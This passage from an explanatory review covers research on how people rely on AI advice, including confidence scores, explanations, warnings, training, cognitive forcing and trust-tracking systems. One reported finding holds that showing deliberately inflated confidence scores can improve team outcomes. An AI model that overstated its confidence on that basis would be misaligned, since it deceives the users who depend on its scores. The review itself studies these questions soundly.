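A person could detect that the aid had become unreliable by counting how often she disagreed with it. With a 96% accurate aid, she should expect about two disagreements in ten. In the last block she would have about eight, which would happen by chance roughly once in 5,000 blocks if the stated figures were true. The earlier drop in the aid's accuracy, from 90% to 60%, is much harder to detect this way. It would have raised her expected disagreements only from 2.6 in ten to 4.4, a difference that chance can easily produce.

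Even with the tally, she would not know whether the aid had failed, the recordings had become harder, or she was tired. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated 96% led participants to question their own judgement rather than the aid. Participants also rated their ability to interpret heart sounds at only 3 out of 5 on average.

The design leaves some doubt about why accuracy declined. The blocks always came in the same order, so the aid was at its worst when participants had been working longest and may have been tired. In the last block, the mismatched images could have confused people regardless of the advice. Either effect should also have lowered the forcing group's unaided accuracy. That accuracy did not fall significantly, but with 24 people the test could have missed a moderate drop.

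It is also unclear how far the results apply in a clinic. A doctor with a patient in the room could spot a bad recommendation from other evidence, such as symptoms and vital signs, but she also has less time and more distractions. In the experiment, the fault drove accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A real fault might come and go or affect only some patients, and most such faults would be harder to notice.

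### Cases unlike the training data

The heart-sound aid got worse on cases of similar difficulty. Machines also fail because the cases change, as the ambulance machine did when noisy calls became more common. Engineers call a case out-of-distribution if it is unlike those the machine was trained and tested on.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, found that people relied on a model more for out-of-distribution cases than for familiar ones. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found that people working with a model came closer to matching its accuracy on out-of-distribution cases than on familiar ones. The first result seems to show that people handle unfamiliar cases worse than familiar ones, and the second seems to show the opposite.

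Liu and colleagues trained simple models for three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and identifying someone's profession from a short online biography. To create unfamiliar cases, they trained the two crime models only on defendants over about 25 and tested them on younger ones. They trained the profession model on longer biographies and tested it on shorter ones. For each task, 1,296 online participants judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, with varying amounts of help from the model. The table shows the accuracy of the model and of people without its help on the same cases.

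| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People were less accurate than the model on familiar cases in every task, whatever help they had. The gap was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases, but people never beat the model by a statistically significant margin.

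A gap can shrink because people do better or because the model does worse. Suppose the answers are yes or no, the model is right on a share a of cases, and people follow it on a share f, without knowing when it is right. Each time they override it, they replace its answer with the opposite one, so

team accuracy − model accuracy = (1 − f) × (1 − 2a)

If the model is right on 70% of familiar cases and people follow it on 80% of them, the team is right 62% of the time, 8 points below the model. If the model is right on only 55% of unfamiliar cases and people follow it on 90% of them, the team is right 54% of the time, one point below the model. In this example, people rely more on the model when it is worse, as in Chiang and Yin's experiment. The gap between the team and the model still narrows, as in Liu's, because overriding a model that is barely better than chance lowers accuracy only slightly.

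The kind of task also matters. On unfamiliar cases, Liu's participants agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often in the two crime tasks, but slightly more often in the profession task, usually by less than two points. Liu and colleagues suggest that a short biography gave people too little information, so they turned to the model. If people also find unfamiliar cases hard, one would expect them to rely more on the model, which may partly explain Chiang and Yin's result.

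Lower agreement in the crime tasks is not evidence that people noticed the model was unreliable. In the pretrial task, they were less likely to share its wrong predictions for younger defendants than for older ones, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people can help to catch a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. But the same difference appeared among participants who received no help and never saw a prediction, so they could not have noticed anything about the model. Their own guesses coincided less often with its errors for younger defendants, which can help a team even if nobody recognises that the model is unreliable.

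The experiment gives another reason to be wary of users' opinions. Some participants could change a defendant's details, such as age or prior arrests, and see how the prediction changed. In the crime tasks, these participants were more likely to call the assistance useful than people given a fixed explanation, but they were no more accurate and agreed with wrong predictions just as often.

### Quiz teams that caught most errors

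People did much better in an experiment based on competitive trivia. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents. Other participants in the project had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer to a question, saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and at least one of the two was right 77.6% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more often than if they had chosen a correct AI answer whenever there was one.

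Gor and colleagues report over-reliance of 1.7% and under-reliance of 3.9%. The detailed figures show that both rates depend heavily on the situation.

| Situation | Error | Rate | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team right at first | Gave up its answer for a wrong one | 1.7% | 666 |
| Team right at first, neither AI agreed | Gave up its answer for a wrong one | 12.9% | 62 |
| Team wrong at first, correct answer available from an AI | Kept its own answer | 3.9% | 998 |
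| Team wrong but confident, correct answer available | Kept its own answer | 16.9% | 178 |
| Team wrong, one AI agreed and the other was right | Kept its own answer | 64.5% | 31 |

The 1.7% is low partly because teams seldom had much reason to drop a correct answer. In 604 of the 666 cases in which they started with the right answer, at least one AI agreed with them. In the other 62, neither AI did, and teams abandoned their answer about one time in eight. These cases most resemble the last block of the heart-sound experiment, and the quiz teams still did far better in them than the physicians did, though 62 cases give only a rough estimate.

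Under-reliance was low for a similar reason. In 820 of the 998 cases, the team was unsure of its answer or had none, so it lost little by switching. The 31 cases where a machine had confirmed the team's mistake account for about half of all the times that teams missed correct advice. The measure can also miss under-reliance, since it would not count a team that dropped one wrong answer for another.

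In the other part of the game, AI teammates could answer questions by themselves, and a wrong answer could cost the team points and its chance to respond. Players could mute one for the rest of the game. One AI identified a "large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat" as Willy Wonka, with 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ. Its team asked to mute it immediately.

Muting the machine helped eight of the nine teams, and teams gained 79% of the points they could have gained by muting perfectly. The machine's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team would mute it. But 73% of muting decisions came too late, and only 9% came at the best moment. Teams muted too early less often, but when they did, they were almost ten questions early on average. A few bad answers at the start could lead a team to mute a machine that would have gained it points.

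Teams also learned over a tournament. When the two machines disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75%. Teams chose which agents to work with before each round or game. Nobody had told them how good the agents were, but their choices came to match the agents' actual performance fairly well.

### Feedback and the ability to check

The quiz teams and the physicians differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, and the quiz agents varied in quality but did not break down. Still, several features of the trivia task would make an unreliable machine easier to notice.

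Quiz players found out quickly whether an answer was right, and the players who learned to avoid Marvin's mistakes on the virtual assembly line got feedback after every decision. A person who disagrees with the machine soon learns from such feedback which of them was wrong. The physicians got no such feedback, so they had to judge the aid largely by how often it agreed with them, as people did in Lu and Yin's experiment. When people lack feedback, repeated disagreement with the machine can also undermine their confidence in themselves, as it may have done in the heart-sound experiment.

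A trivia answer is also often easier to verify than to produce. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team said nitrogen, and one AI agreed. The other reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and recommended carbon with 93% confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check that the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The word "abnormal" beside a heart sound gives a physician nothing comparable to check.

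Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, although these features were weak signs of a correct answer. They also favoured explanations that cited specific clues as evidence, and these were more likely to be right.

Errors can be easier to notice when answers are open-ended. Willy Wonka is an absurd answer to a question about Christ, but "abnormal" is a plausible description of almost any heart sound. Agreement between machines is also more informative when answers are open-ended, because two machines that are both wrong about a trivia question will usually give different answers, while two that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question must give the same one. In the cases that Gor and colleagues analysed, all of which had a correct answer among the options, quiz teams that switched to an answer both machines had given were right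 every time.

Finally, the two groups began with different expectations. The physicians had read that their aid was 96% accurate, and the calculation above shows how strongly that figure favours the machine in any disagreement. The quiz players at first knew only the agents' nicknames and had to judge them by what they saw. The question writers had also deliberately included material that AI systems find difficult, and the players could discuss each answer with human teammates.

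Repeating the heart-sound experiment, but giving half the participants the right answer after each recording, would show how much feedback helps. Many workplaces could not provide feedback as quickly as the quiz did, because they learn the right answers late or never. Even the quiz teams, which saw their machines' mistakes within seconds, usually let an unreliable machine keep answering for too long.

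## Helping people judge when to rely on a machine

When feedback comes late or never, designers can instead help people by showing them the estimated chance that each of a machine's answers is right, teaching them beforehand where it tends to fail, or making them think before they see its advice. The person still makes every decision. Trials of these methods have produced some clear gains, several null results and a few cases in which the help made people's decisions worse.

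### Confidence scores

Confidence scores are meant to show which of a machine's answers are likely to be wrong, since its overall accuracy does not. Suppose a machine is right on 95% of one half of its cases and 65% of the other half, while a person working alone is right on 75% of both. If the scores are accurate, she can follow the machine on the first half and her own judgement on the second, and be right on (95 + 75) / 2 = 85% of cases, which is better than either could do alone. If the machine shows 85% where it should show 65%, she will follow it everywhere and be right on 80%. If it shows 70% where it should show 95%, she will ignore it everywhere and be right on 75%.

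*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that people gained less from an AI's advice when its confidence scores were too high or too low. In the study, 126 people identified the city in a photograph from three choices, then saw an AI's answer with a percentage confidence score and could revise their own. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. When the average score matched the AI's accuracy, its advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The gain was 7.2 points with inflated scores, which led people to adopt more wrong advice, and 6.5 points with deflated scores, which led them to reject more correct advice.

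Only 11 of the 42 people who saw inflated scores recognised that the scores were too high, and only 12 of the 42 who saw deflated scores recognised that they were too low.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants during practice whether the scores were too high or too low, gave the right answer after each case, and summarised the AI's performance at the end. About three-quarters of those with inaccurate scores now recognised the fault, but they did not make significantly better use of the AI. People with the overconfident AI adopted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. They only needed to take about ten points off each score to correct for the overconfidence, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were right as often as before.

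Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, expressed confidence with labels instead of percentages. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with scripted advice, which was right on ten puzzles and labeled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label was helpful, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and people's accuracy rose by 20 points after they saw the advice. On seven the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five had a medium label.

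The 20-point gain is probably near the limit of what confidence displays can achieve, because these helpful labels were never wrong. Fregosi and colleagues call them calibrated, but a statistically calibrated machine still makes some confident mistakes. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the 18-point gap.

Across the fifteen puzzles with a high or low label, the label was helpful on eight and misleading on seven, hardly better than chance. People still accepted more of the advice when the label was high, and rated that advice as more useful.

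Other trials also give mixed results. A 2023 review by He and colleagues describes one experiment in which people switched to an AI's answer more often when its confidence score was high, and another in which adding scores did not improve accuracy. A score can also change how people see their own ability. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves drifted towards the AI's. For most participants, this made their self-assessment less accurate, and they then adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions.

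Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, present evidence that people can do better when an AI appears more confident than it is, so accurate scores may not be the best ones to show. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight. For example, someone who mentally takes ten points off every score will do best with scores that are ten points too high. But this depends on people not knowing that the scores are inflated. Participants in Li's second experiment became less willing to take correct advice once they knew.

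### When the person knows something the machine doesn't

Even perfectly calibrated scores can mislead a person who has information the machine lacks. Suppose a machine reads chest scans and scores each patient's chance of having a disease. Old scars raise the score because they look like the disease. The doctor knows from a patient's history when a mark is probably a scar, and in those cases she thinks the disease is unlikely. The table shows how many of every 100 patients with each score have the disease.

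| | Machine's score 40% | Machine's score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks disease unlikely | 28 of 80 (35%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Doctor thinks disease likely | 12 of 20 (60%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The scores are calibrated, since 40% of patients with the lower score and 60% with the higher score have the disease. The doctor's own judgement is also sound, because the disease is more common among patients she thinks are likely to have it. Suppose a further test is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 30%. Among the patients she thinks are unlikely to have the disease, she should test those with a score of 40% and skip those with a score of 60%. No sensible doctor would do that without seeing the table, because it means testing patients with the lower score and not those with the higher one.

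Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that there are infinitely many situations like this, in which nobody who gives more weight to higher scores can make the best decisions. They propose that scores should also be aligned with the person's own confidence. If h is her confidence before she sees the score and b is the machine's score, alignment requires that

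P(disease | h, b) ≤ P(disease | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

When the doctor and the machine are both at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the disease must be at least as common in the first group. The top row of the table breaks this rule, because the chance of disease falls from 35% to 20% as the score rises. If scores are perfectly aligned, a person can make the best decisions while always giving more weight to higher scores.

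Developers can align the scores by calibrating them separately for each level of the person's confidence. When the doctor's confidence is low, the machine would show 35% instead of 40%, and 20% instead of 60%. For her other patients, it would show 60% instead of 40%, and 70% instead of 60%. The system needs the doctor's confidence level as an input before it displays a score, and its developers need enough past cases at every level.

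The evidence for a practical benefit is still limited. The 2023 paper analysed existing data from four tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and recognising cities. People with AI help outperformed the AI alone only on the task with the best-aligned scores, but the tasks differed in many other ways, so alignment may not explain the result.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's estimate and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When people's first guess was the worse bet, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than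 those in the worst-aligned group.

That comparison probably overstates what better scores can do, because the groups also saw different evidence. In the worst-aligned group, the visible cards tended to support the AI's estimate when it was inaccurate, so people had less reason to suspect a mistake. A fairer test selected the cards in the same way and changed only the scores. Realigning the scores cut the largest violation of the rule from 20 percentage points to 12, but people chose the better colour only about 2 percentage points more often. The researchers expect closer alignment to produce a larger gain, but they have not yet tested this.

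Alignment might also help people learn when to rely on a machine. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analyse an idealised learner who finds out the right answer after every case. They measure her regret, which is the total she loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. If she has H levels of confidence, the machine has B possible scores and she sees T cases, then in the worst case

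regret without alignment grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T)

regret with perfect alignment need grow no faster than √(H × T × log T)

Without alignment, a person may have to learn separately what to do for every combination of their own confidence and the machine's score. With alignment, they only have to find one cut-off score for each level of their confidence. Ten times as many possible scores would roughly triple the expression for learning without alignment and leave the expression for learning with alignment unchanged. This result is about mathematical learners, and people may learn differently. It also assumes full feedback, which many workplaces lack.

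### Explanations

An explanation shows a person what led to the machine's answer, for example by highlighting words in a text, marking part of an image or presenting similar past cases. It is meant to help the person reject an answer that rests on something irrelevant. If an explanation showed that the ambulance machine was responding to the hum of an old switchboard, a dispatcher could ignore its warning.

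Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, such features made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. But 22, including some of the same studies, found that the format mattered and that some explanations added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. In one of the better-designed studies, researchers varied whether the advice was correct, and explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

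Results outside medicine are also inconsistent. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations helped people with loan decisions but not with decisions about pretrial release, and another in which showing the factors behind a prediction did not improve reliance. They also cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations encouraged blind trust.

According to research that Fregosi and colleagues summarise, a plausible explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer, and an incoherent one can make them reject a right answer. In both cases, people judge the answer by the quality of the explanation. That works only if good explanations accompany right answers and the person knows enough to recognise a good one. A doctor can see that a heat map has marked a pen stroke on the skin instead of a mole. But if it marks the mole, she still doesn't know whether the machine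 has classified the mole correctly.

### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

People can be warned when a case is unlike those in the machine's training data. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested such warnings on tasks in which people adjusted an AI's numerical predictions. Their adjustments should have been small for familiar cases and large for unfamiliar ones, but they were too similar. Suppose the best adjustment is 2 for a familiar case and 20 for an unfamiliar one. Someone who always adjusts by 11 is wrong by 9 every time, even though her average adjustment is right.

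People who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases ended up, on average, 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind. In a second experiment, a warning on unfamiliar cases reduced this distance by 35%, an endorsement on familiar ones reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. In a third experiment, the messages also worked when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

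These are among the best results for any method in this section, but a warning helps only if the system can detect that a case is unfamiliar. That is easy when a case consists of a few numbers. For example, a program trained on houses of up to 300 square metres can flag one of 500. Photographs and free text have no simple range, so a detector has to estimate how unusual they are, and it will miss some unfamiliar cases.

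When a detector misses an unfamiliar case, a person may handle it worse than they would without any warnings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, the machine is wrong on 40% of those, and the detector flags 70 of them. The other 30 contain about 12 errors, and a person who has learned to look for warnings will probably check those cases less carefully. Marking them as reliable would make this worse.

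Some failures would also never trigger a warning. The blood oxygen reading that misled the medical aid in Nairobi was an ordinary number, so a program that checked for unusual readings would not have flagged it.

### Disclosing limitations before use

Help given beforehand takes no time during the work, but people have to remember it and recognise when it applies. The simplest kind is telling people about a system's weaknesses.

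In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this with 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin marks. For each mark, participants saw a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score that indicated how closely the image resembled the training data. Before they started, one group saw no example assessments, a second saw examples on which the AI was confident, a third saw examples on which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the result.

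The examples made little difference. The fifth group's ratings of individual cases differed from those of the group with no examples in only some of the analyses. What people had learned beforehand explained only about 3% of the variation in how well their trust in individual assessments matched measures of the AI's performance.

The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the AI's performance, but the same pattern could also appear if nobody had noticed any. If everyone gave every AI a rating of 70%, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would appear well calibrated, and people whose AI was right half the time would not. The average rating was about 70%, and the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

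The researchers also found no evidence that people's calibration improved over the 15 cases, although their case-by-case model of this did not give reliable estimates. Participants got no feedback on which assessments were right, so they had little to learn from. The disclosure had a similar weakness, because people learned from it that the AI was fragile but not which of the 15 assessments were likely to be wrong.

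### Teaching people where a machine errs

Better onboarding would tell people which cases to watch for. Suppose 60% of calls are clear and 40% are noisy, and the ambulance service tells its dispatchers that the machine is right on 98% of clear calls and 70% of noisy ones, while a dispatcher working alone is right on 85% of both. If dispatchers follow the machine on clear calls and use their own judgement on noisy ones, they will be right on 0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 85% = 92.8% of calls, compared with 86.8% for the machine alone.

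Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. They found that the descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and leading them to rely on it more where it was strong.

Other researchers let people discover the pattern in a machine's errors through practice. In Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag's *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, people work through selected examples and get help generalising from them. This is meant to give them an accurate mental model of the machine's errors sooner than ordinary experience would. In a trial with online workers, performance improved among those who drew the right lessons from the examples. This is weaker evidence than an improvement among everyone taught would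 be, because people who draw the right lessons may also be better at the task.

Someone has to find the pattern in a machine's errors before people can learn it, whether by reading about the errors or practising on them. The pattern also has to be simple enough to remember, and an update to the machine can make what people learned out of date.

Machine-learning literacy lessons are more general, teaching people how such systems learn and why they can fail on cases unlike their training data. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) compared several kinds of tutorial. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task. None of the tutorials changed reliance among people who were worse at it, and knowing that a model may be wrong is of limited use to someone who has no better answer.

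Strong and colleagues report that in healthcare studies with targeted training, participants, particularly novices, made better diagnoses and relied on the tools more appropriately. The studies covered different tools and kinds of training, so they don't show which lessons work.

### Debugging as training

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested the hypothesis that people judge an AI better after looking for its mistakes. The 234 participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there. They judged ten reviews with help from an AI that was right on eight, and later judged ten more with the same level of help. Between the two sets, 177 of them debugged the AI on eight other reviews. They said whether its answer was correct, adjusted the words it had highlighted as evidence, and then learned what they had missed. The other 57 judged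 the same number of reviews without debugging or feedback.

The training did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy or help them rely on it more appropriately. Most measures got slightly worse among those who had debugged.

| People who debugged the AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched when wrong and the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
| Held firm when right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

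The last two rows add up to 102% before the training and 91% after it. Random switching would give about 100%, so people were no better at telling good advice from bad. They mainly became less willing to change their minds, which hurt them because the AI was better at the task than they were.

One likely reason is that the training exaggerated the AI's faults. The researchers had chosen debugging examples in which the AI was right only half the time, partly to avoid revealing its true accuracy. But participants across the study already underestimated the AI, thinking it was right on only about six reviews in ten when it was right on eight. The training was designed to make them more critical, although they needed to trust the AI more.

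People who saw the AI's worst failures first had the largest drop in how often they switched to correct advice, from 43% to 29%. The researchers suspect a bad first impression, but the differences between the orders were not statistically significant. The sessions also lasted 51 minutes on average instead of the expected 30, so tiredness may have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

### Cognitive forcing

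All the methods so far give people more information, but people may not use it if they accept the machine's answer as soon as it appears. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs meant to prevent this. In one, people had to record their own decision before they saw the AI's advice. In another, they had to wait for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked for it.

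These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The designs may therefore be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept an answer without checking it.

Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's advice takes time. If a clinical officer sees 60 patients a day and spends an extra 30 seconds on each, she loses half an hour. In a busy clinic, she may start to enter a token answer just to reach the advice, and the record will then show an independent judgement that she never made.

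Cognitive forcing can help only if the person could notice the error by thinking harder. It did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, where participants could not discover by listening carefully that the aid's stated accuracy no longer held. The results of Li's, Fregosi's and He's experiments are consistent with this. All their participants recorded an answer before they saw the advice, but many still followed misleading scores or rejected good advice. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show whether forcing made the errors less common.

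Recording a person's first answer also provides a measure of her confidence before the machine's confidence can influence it. A system needs this measure to align its scores.

### Raising trust and improving its match with capability

Many trials measure only whether people trust a system more. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, developed an AI that outlines damaged areas on spinal scans and can also produce a coloured map of its uncertainty, showing where the outline may be wrong. The AI misclassified 2.1% of the image in the third of test scans with the lowest uncertainty, compared with 18.4% in the third with the highest.

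Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans, half of them with the maps. Their average trust in the outlines was 3.2 out of 5 without a map and 3.8 with one. Whether this increase is a benefit, as the researchers present it, depends on which outlines the physicians trusted more. The researchers chose ten scans with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones, but they do not report trust separately for each group. The table shows two invented patterns that would each raise the average from 3.2 to 3.8.

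| Quality of the AI's outline | Trust without maps | With maps, if trust rises everywhere | With maps, if trust follows quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Middling | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Poor | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Average | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

In the first pattern, the maps make physicians trust poor outlines more, which could lead a surgeon to plan an operation based on a mistake. In the second, the maps help physicians tell good outlines from poor ones.

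Some other results give reason for caution. The physicians also rated the outlines as better when they had the maps, although the two sets of scans were meant to be comparable. They spent 39 seconds on each scan instead of 45, which could mean they looked in the right places or checked less. The maps flagged the wrong area in four of the five scans on which the AI had plainly failed, but the paper doesn't report whether the physicians caught those errors.

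This gap in the evidence is common. Of the 140 healthcare studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, mostly by asking people about it. Only six measured whether trust matched the AI's performance.

The warnings about unfamiliar cases came closest to improving that match, because people adjusted the AI's predictions more when the predictions needed more adjustment. Fregosi's helpful labels also worked, but only because they were never wrong. Telling Li's participants that an AI was overconfident made them reject more of its advice, both right and wrong, and debugging had a similar effect on He's participants. Both methods lowered trust without making people better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

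## Systems that track trust or decide who handles each case

Confidence scores, warnings and training leave people to work out for themselves when to rely on a machine. A system can instead act on an estimate of the person's trust or skill. It can prompt someone who seems to rely on it too much, choose actions meant to change their trust, or assign each case to either the person or itself, depending on which is more likely to get it right.

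### Prompting people who rely on the machine too much

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes a system that monitors people's choices and shows them a cue when their trust seems wrong. It starts from three probabilities: P_auto, the chance that the machine will do a task successfully; P_man, the chance that the person will do it successfully by hand; and P_trust, the person's estimate of P_auto.

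A person over-trusts the machine, strictly speaking, whenever P_trust is higher than P_auto. But the system can't observe P_trust, and a questionnaire after every task would get in the way of the work. Okamura and Yamada therefore add P̂_man, which is the person's estimate of her own chance of success, and define the two errors as

over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

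Each line gives what the person believes, then what is true. The system can infer her belief from her choice, because someone who hands a task to the machine presumably thinks it will do better than she would. The system has to estimate what is true from other evidence, such as how well its sensors work in the current weather and how well she did in practice runs.

These definitions exclude errors of trust that don't affect the choice. If a person is right 75% of the time and thinks a 90% reliable machine is 99% reliable, she overestimates it but is still right to use it.

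A single over-trusting choice could be a slip, so the system flags each one but shows a cue only when the current choice and at least one of the previous two are flagged. In the run below, a person who is right on 75% of road inspections can do each one by hand or leave it to a drone. A storm begins after checkpoint 6.

| Checkpoint | Drone's reliability | Person's choice | Flagged | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
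| 6 | 90% | Automatic | No | No |
| 7 | 50% | Automatic | Yes | No |
| 8 | 50% | Automatic | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 50% | By hand | No | No |
| 10 | 50% | Automatic | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | 50% | By hand | No | No |
| 12 | 50% | By hand | No | No |
| 13 | 50% | Automatic | Yes | No |

She gets a second cue at checkpoint 10 because her choice at checkpoint 8 still counts. By checkpoint 13 she has made two good choices in a row, so the system doesn't respond to a single lapse.

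Okamura and Yamada tested the method for over-trust with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. They recruited 194 people online and analysed the 116 who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. The other 78 had steered the drone off course and run out of time. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability, which fell from 90% to 50% when a storm began. One group got no cues. Each of the other groups got a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the text "This choice might not be a good idea."

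| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Text | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without cues hardly changed their behaviour, although they could hear the thunder and see the indicator drop. The text cue had the largest effect, perhaps because it was the only one that mentioned the choice. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but people who saw the text scored significantly higher than people without cues on a measure of how well they told potholes from sound road.

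People who inspected by hand during the storm were right 86% of the time. If the cues changed only how often people inspected by hand, accuracy should have been about 0.22 × 86% + 0.78 × 50% = 58% without cues and 73% with the text. The actual figures were close to these, so the text seems to have worked simply by getting people to use the drone less.

The researchers recorded only choices, so it is unclear whether it also corrected participants' trust. Someone who reads that her choice might not be a good idea may simply comply, and she would probably comply even if the system had misjudged the weather. The system could not make that mistake here, because the experimenters set the drone's reliability themselves. People also choose automation for reasons other than accuracy, such as saving time. Okamura and Yamada suggest allowing for this by multiplying P_man by a factor below 1 when a person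 would rather be doing something else.

### Planning with trust as a hidden state

A robot can also influence trust through the order of its actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) studied a robot arm that clears a table with a person's help. Inexperienced users often stopped it from moving a wine glass, although it could do so safely.

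The researchers planned the robot's moves with a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. Theirs has four main parts:

- **State:** the objects still on the table, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7.
- **Observation:** the robot can detect the objects and whether the person steps in, but not her trust.
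- **Action:** the robot reaches for one of the remaining objects.
- **Reward:** the team gains or loses points depending on the object and the outcome.

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After each move, the program updates its probabilities for the seven levels of trust, using patterns learned from 222 people. Their trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it fell most among those who had trusted the robot most. The program then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over the whole task.

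The rewards explain why an easy object should come first. If a person thinks the robot will succeed with probability b, letting it take the glass is worth v = 3b − 9(1 − b) points to her, which is positive only if b is above 75%. Letting it take a bottle can never cost anything. Chen's model makes her choice a matter of probability:

P(she lets the robot continue) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

For the glass, this gives 35% when b is 70% and 86% when b is 90%. Suppose a few successes with bottles would raise b from 70% to 90%, and the robot never fails. The glass is worth an average of 1.1 points (0.35 × 3) if the robot tries it first, and 2.6 points (0.86 × 3) if the robot starts with the bottles.

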